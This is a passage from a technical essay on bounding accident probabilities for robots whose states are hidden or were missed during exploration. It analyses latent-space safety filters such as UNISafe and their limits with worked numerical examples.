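They propose limiting how far away the extra states can be instead of how many there are. The tester assumes that every state in the machine lies within a few inputs of a state the tester's standard routes reach. If the limit for the server is two inputs, the machine can have as many as 9,309 states. Several established methods, including that of Vasilevskii and Chow, already produce test suites that detect every fault under this assumption. A suite designed for two extra states therefore covers far larger machines than its designers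 claimed. Three other well-known methods don't always produce suites that detect every fault under this assumption.

The size of the suite still grows exponentially with the distance limit. Reaching the vehicle's last hidden state from the start takes seven correct digits, so the limit has to be seven, and the tester again has to enter all 100 million codes.

### What determinism, decodability and a state bound each contribute

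The keypad shows how the assumptions work together.

| What the tester can rely on | Trials needed to rule out a secret code |
|---|---|
| Deterministic transitions and a readable state | 80 for the eight-state vehicle, with no state bound needed |
| Deterministic transitions, hidden state, at most eight states | 100 million codes |
| Deterministic transitions, hidden state, no state bound | no finite number is enough |
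| Readable state, but transitions may be random | no finite number is enough without a bound such as p_min |

Determinism means that trying a choice once in a state shows where it always leads. Decodability lets the tester recognise a state and avoid exploring it again, so with eight states and ten choices in each, it has 80 choices to try rather than 10⁸ sequences of choices. When different states look alike, a bound on the number of states limits how many inputs are needed to tell them apart. This makes the test finite, but it may still be far too long to run.

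For a physical robot, determinism is often the hardest of the three to justify. If a wheel slips once in a million turns, the depot robot's 12 trials will almost certainly miss it, and the table will look complete. Even such rare deviations can make STEEL fail. Levine and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm for episodes with resets tolerates them if they occur, on average, at most once in 4S episodes, because a reset stops an error from spreading.

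The robot can test for slips by repeating its trials, but this removes most of the savings in trials. To show with 95% confidence that none of the 12 actions has more than a 1% chance of an unexpected outcome, it needs about 550 identical results for each, or 6,600 trials instead of 12. Determinism is much easier to justify for a simulator whose code uses no random numbers.

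## Bounding the danger from latent states that were missed

If transitions are random and nobody can justify a value for p_min or η_min, the list of latent states found by exploration may be incomplete. The strongest claim left is that it includes every latent state reachable with probability above ε, so a safety check that uses the list has to allow for rarer states that may be missing.

### An "unknown" state that counts as unsafe

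The check adds a state called "unknown" to the learned model to represent every latent state that exploration missed. It treats entering this state as an accident, even though most missed states may be harmless. RMAX instead rewards the robot for reaching unknown states.

With this extra state, we can bound the danger for every policy:

1. Follow an episode until the robot first enters a missed state. Until then it has only been in listed states, so the learned model describes what happened, apart from errors in its estimated probabilities.
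2. An accident therefore requires one of two things. Either the robot reaches a listed dangerous state without passing through a missed one, or it enters a missed state. The check treats every episode of the second kind as an accident, whatever happens afterwards.
3. No policy enters a given missed state with probability above μ(s), which is below ε. At most S states are missing, so the robot enters any of them with probability at most S·ε.

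For every policy, then,

accident probability per episode ≤ probability in the learned model + model error + S·ε.

Mhammedi and colleagues use the same sum in their proof for MusIK, to limit how much reachability they lose by stopping at rare states.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a guarantee for ε = 0.01 and has found nine states out of a known maximum of ten. At most one state is missing, so the extra term is 0.01. The learned model gives right-right-right an accident probability of zero, so the check gives an upper bound of 1%. The true probability is 0.1%, so the bound is pessimistic but correct.

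The extra term covers missed states only. Merged states belong to the model error, and lowering ε does nothing about them.

### Why the number of states matters

Even if each missed state is rarely reached, the probability of entering one of them can be high. With ε = 0.01, an explorer may miss all 1,000 bays behind the conveyor and still satisfy its guarantee, and the robot then enters a missed state in every episode. With the correct number of states S, the bound Sε is above 10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Someone who wrongly believed there were at most 20 states would calculate a bound of 0.2 and trust it.

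With MusIK, the safety check adds no new assumption, because the user already has to supply an upper bound on S. When the robot can observe its states, the methods of Wagenmaker and colleagues and of Ridel and Cohen bound the total directly, without multiplying by S.

A tester who has already chosen one policy can also get a bound without S. They fix the list of states, run the policy n more times and watch for any state that isn't on the list. Seeing an unlisted state is a single event named in advance, so if it never occurs, the rule of three bounds the probability that a run reaches any missed state at 3/n. This requires recognising an unlisted state, which a decoder with a fixed set of labels can't do. The bound also applies only to that policy, so retraining it means repeating the test.

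### Ten thousand episodes with a 1% allowance

Suppose an environment has at most 100 latent states, the robot will run 10,000 episodes, and its owner accepts a 1% chance that it ever enters a missed state. The chance over the whole deployment is at most 10,000 · S · ε, even if the robot changes its policy between episodes. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives

ε = 0.01/(10,000 · 100) = 10⁻⁸.

The number of episodes this takes depends mainly on whether it grows with 1/ε or 1/ε². The last column of the table assumes four actions and episodes of ten steps, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

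| Method | States | Growth | 1/ε or 1/ε² alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | observed | 1/ε | 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| MusIK | hidden | 1/ε² | 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁴⁷ |

Even the most favourable number of episodes, 10⁸, would take one robot 190 years at one episode per minute. A thousand robots exploring in parallel would need ten weeks. At the 1/ε² rate, one robot would need 19 billion years.

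At the 1/ε rate, exploration takes 10,000 times as many episodes (S divided by the allowance) as the deployment. This ratio stays the same for longer deployments, but at the 1/ε² rate it grows in proportion to their length. For one fixed policy, the tester's method above takes fewer episodes. To show that the total probability of reaching an unlisted state is below 10⁻⁶ per episode, it needs 3 million runs in which none appears.

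The 1% also holds only if the coverage guarantee holds. If that guarantee has a 5% chance of failing, the owner's overall chance of trouble could be 6%. Reducing the chance of failure, δ, takes few extra episodes, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

A threshold chosen for reward is far too loose when the first visit to a missed state may destroy the robot. With a tolerance of 0.5 points out of 10, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which allows up to 25 visits to missed states on average during the deployment. That many visits would hardly affect the robot's average reward.

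Exploring this thoroughly is dangerous. Kueffner and colleagues note that methods like theirs deliberately explore unsafe states, unlike methods that must stay safe while learning. If the policy most likely to cause some accident does so once in a million episodes, 10⁸ episodes of exploration could cause up to 100 such accidents on average. Exploring in a simulator avoids the damage, but the certificate then applies to the simulator rather than the real system.

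### When the environment changes

The bound uses μ(s), which is specific to one environment. Suppose somebody waxes the warehouse floor after exploration, and a right turn at the top of the ramp sends the robot over the edge 20% of the time instead of 0.2%. The edge's μ(s) rises from 0.001 to 0.1. An explorer with ε = 0.01 was allowed to miss the edge before the change, and it can't tell from its old data that the edge is now 100 times easier to reach.

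We can extend the bound to small changes in the environment. If each step turns out differently with probability at most Δ, an episode of H steps turns out differently with probability at most H·Δ, so the extra term becomes S·ε + H·Δ. In the worked example, S·ε is 10⁻⁶ and H is 10, so a Δ of 10⁻⁷ doubles the extra term. Nobody could show by testing a real floor that it differs from the explored one by less than 10⁻⁷ per step. The same calculation applies to the gap between a simulator and the real warehouse.

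### Safety filters in the latent space of a world model

Robotics researchers mostly work without such bounds. They train a world model, a network that turns images into latent states and predicts how actions change them, and use it to stop dangerous actions while the robot is running. The latent states here are long lists of numbers, unlike the short lists in earlier sections. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced the latent safety filter, the version of this approach that the later work extends.

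People first label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a margin ℓ(z) that is negative for failed latent states z. A second network then learns a value V(z) from imagined futures:

V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest expected V(next state) over all actions.

V(z) is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid failure. In one simulated episode, a robot arm knocks two blocks. V turns negative at step 14, when the blocks begin to tip, but the classifier doesn't detect the failure until step 28, when they have fallen. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and checks its value. If the value is too low, the filter replaces the action with the safest one it has learned.

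In a simulated test of 50 runs, the arm toppled a block in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it. On a real arm picking up an open bag of Skittles, a badly trained policy spilled some in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled a single Skittle.

These successes depended on training the world model on failures, including 150 demonstrations of deliberate spills for the Skittles task. Nakamura and colleagues say that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, and that it has no formal assurance. Leaving a danger out of the training data makes the filter too permissive, but other gaps can make it too cautious. When the team trained a simulated car's model without any right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

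They also changed the environment. A filter trained on a red Skittles bag still prevented spills with green and purple bags and with a black cloth on the table, but not with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and papery. They attribute the failure to the model never having learned how the new bags move, even though the image encoder recognised them as similar.

A filter of this kind can also let through a rare accident even when its model predicts the accident's probability exactly. When transitions are random, V averages over the next states. Suppose the foot of the ramp has a margin of 1, the edge has a margin of −1, and a right turn at the top leads to the edge with probability 0.002. The turn then scores 0.998 − 0.002 = 0.996, far above the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 used in the manipulation experiments. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several imagined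 outcomes instead of the average, but the edge would appear among 100 such outcomes only 18% of the time.

The original filter needs retraining for every new kind of danger. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training one filter on many possible dangers, each given as an image from the training data. The user can then specify a new danger at runtime with an image of it. This helps after the first accident or near miss, but there is no image of a state that exploration missed.

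### Measuring unfamiliarity

Seo and colleagues added something close to the "unknown" state to the latent safety filter. Their version, UNISafe, treats any action with sufficiently unfamiliar consequences as a failure, like a collision. Because V accounts for future failures, the filter also keeps the robot out of situations from which it could no longer avoid unfamiliar ones.

To measure unfamiliarity, they train five or ten extra networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. The networks start from different random weights. They tend to agree where training data are plentiful, while elsewhere little forces them to. Each network predicts a probability distribution, and the score, called the Jensen–Rényi divergence, is

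entropy of the pooled prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions,

where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose the networks have to predict a coin toss. If all of them say "heads or tails, 50% each", both terms are 0.69 and the score is 0. If half of them are certain of heads and half of tails, the pooled prediction is the same, but each individual entropy is zero, so the score is 0.69. The score therefore ignores ordinary randomness and responds to a lack of knowledge.

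It also has to account for the action, because the predicted state can look familiar even when the prediction is nonsense. In a test with a simulated car, a method that checked only the latent state detected 56% of the unsafe states, compared with 95% for UNISafe.

### What the calibration guarantees

The filter needs a threshold above which an action counts as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set it with conformal prediction, a method that derives error rates from held-out data. For a real robot playing Jenga, they used 30 held-out runs:

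1. For each run, find the score that at most 10% of its steps exceed.
2. Sort these 30 numbers and take the 28th smallest as the threshold.

If a new run comes from the same distribution as the training runs, there is at least a 90% probability that at least 90% of its steps score at or below the threshold. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets. For a single calibration set of 30 runs, Seo and colleagues' formula implies about a 4% chance that the true probability is below 80%.

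The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar runs, but it can't limit how often the filter overlooks an unfamiliar danger, because the calibration data contain no examples of one. For example, a broken detector that always outputs the same number would satisfy the guarantee. Its threshold would equal that number, so it would never raise an alarm.

A score above the threshold reliably indicates an unfamiliar transition only if unfamiliar transitions are common enough. Seo and colleagues argue that it is reliable because such scores are rare in familiar runs, but that rarity isn't enough. If one transition in 1,000 is unfamiliar and 5% of the others exceed the threshold, at most about 2% of the transitions above the threshold are unfamiliar.

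The method certifies one component and doesn't guarantee a zero failure rate for the whole system. It also assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state. When even the safest known action scores above the threshold, an added rule makes the robot halt and ask for human help.

### How well the filter works

The car experiments are the most informative about missed states because the experimenters knew the true unsafe region. In one, UNISafe was trained on 1,000 runs that never entered the forbidden zone, and it correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the experimenters raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states. The result therefore depends heavily on a threshold that nobody could check against the true unsafe region in an unknown environment.

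Another experiment started with 1,000 expert runs that avoided the danger, then added random runs, some of which entered it. The table shows the average of two accuracies, one on safe states and one on unsafe states. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Random runs added | Original filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
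| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Treating anything unfamiliar as unsafe helped most when the data contained few or no failures. With 500 random runs it made no difference, because the data then included enough failures for the ordinary filter.

The simulated car also shows that unfamiliar territory can be harmless. Driving out of the training area was safe but unfamiliar, so the experimenters tracked the car's true position and switched off the penalty there, an exception that requires access to the true state.

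In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of runs that ended in neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%. A variant that didn't separate randomness from lack of knowledge failed in 18% of runs, but another 28% ended in neither success nor failure.

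Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the real Jenga tower collapse. The tower collapsed again in 82% of replays with the original filter and in 8% with UNISafe. This is a large improvement for sequences chosen because they had failed, but it isn't comparable to a bound of 10⁻⁶ per episode. The test also doesn't show how UNISafe handles entirely new dangers, since the training data included 90 failures.

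### When all the predictors agree and are wrong

Cao and Bansal (2026) show in *When World Models Lie* how the disagreement score can fail. They trained a model of a simulated car on a normal floor, then added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Because the networks had all been trained on the same floor, they made the same wrong predictions in the zone. The score was no higher there than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

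Another 2026 filter, ACoFi, failed for a similar reason. It becomes more cautious when its value estimates disagree with a target calculated from the same world model. In the slippery zone, the estimates and the target still agreed, but both were wrong about the car.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next predicted state, and the filter uses the lowest value of V inside that ball. The filter therefore intervenes earlier when recent errors are larger. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once, and the filter steered the car away in time.

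They then tested four filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the model received camera images ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the others. UNISafe did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, since that action was unfamiliar. In a separate simulation with altered timing and delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, because it kept classifying ordinary states as unfamiliar. The same kind of score that was too low for the car was therefore too high for the arm.

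Their method's coverage theorem bounds prediction errors, not accidents. With the hardware settings and a run of 100 steps, it guarantees with only 75% confidence that the error exceeds the radius in at most 62% of steps. The theorem also assumes that deployed runs resemble the calibration runs, which can fail once the filter makes recovery moves that the calibration data lack. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

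It also relies on V capturing the danger. The car's model had learned about obstacles, and only the speed was new. If the training data contained nothing like the accident, V may rate every state in the ball as safe.

### Monitoring instead of more exploration

Reaching ε = 10⁻⁸ takes a lot of exploration, and a monitor that responds to rare states during deployment could reduce the amount needed. If the monitor stops the robot in time in at least a fraction c of the cases in which it would otherwise enter a missed state, the extra term shrinks from S·ε to (1 − c)·S·ε. With c = 0.99, the deployment above needs ε = 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁸, which reduces exploration by a factor of 100 if it scales as 1/ε and by a factor of 10,000 if it scales as 1/ε².

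A monitor is most useful when something unusual precedes the accident. The floor that the robot can reach only by a sequence of 20 turns would look unfamiliar when the robot arrived, and it could halt before doing anything there. The slippery zone produced prediction errors several steps before the collision.

There is no such warning on the ramp. Suppose the robot has turned right at the top 500 times without an accident, which has a 37% chance. All the networks have been trained on many examples of this action and predict a safe arrival at the foot, so the disagreement score is low. Comparing predictions with images doesn't help either, because every prediction is correct until the wheel is over the edge. The accident is a rare outcome of a familiar action, and more data without an accident only bring the networks' predictions closer together. Seo and colleagues acknowledge the general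 problem that a transition can count as familiar even though the model's prediction is wrong.

S·ε is still a valid bound for this kind of danger, since it depends only on how rarely any policy can reach the state. The bound also holds for a policy with a filter, so the two can safely be used together. But claiming the smaller term (1 − c)·S·ε requires evidence for c. Testers could gather some by hiding hazards for the monitor to catch, much like the hidden states proposed for the combination lock, but the result would hold only for the kinds of hazard they had thought of.
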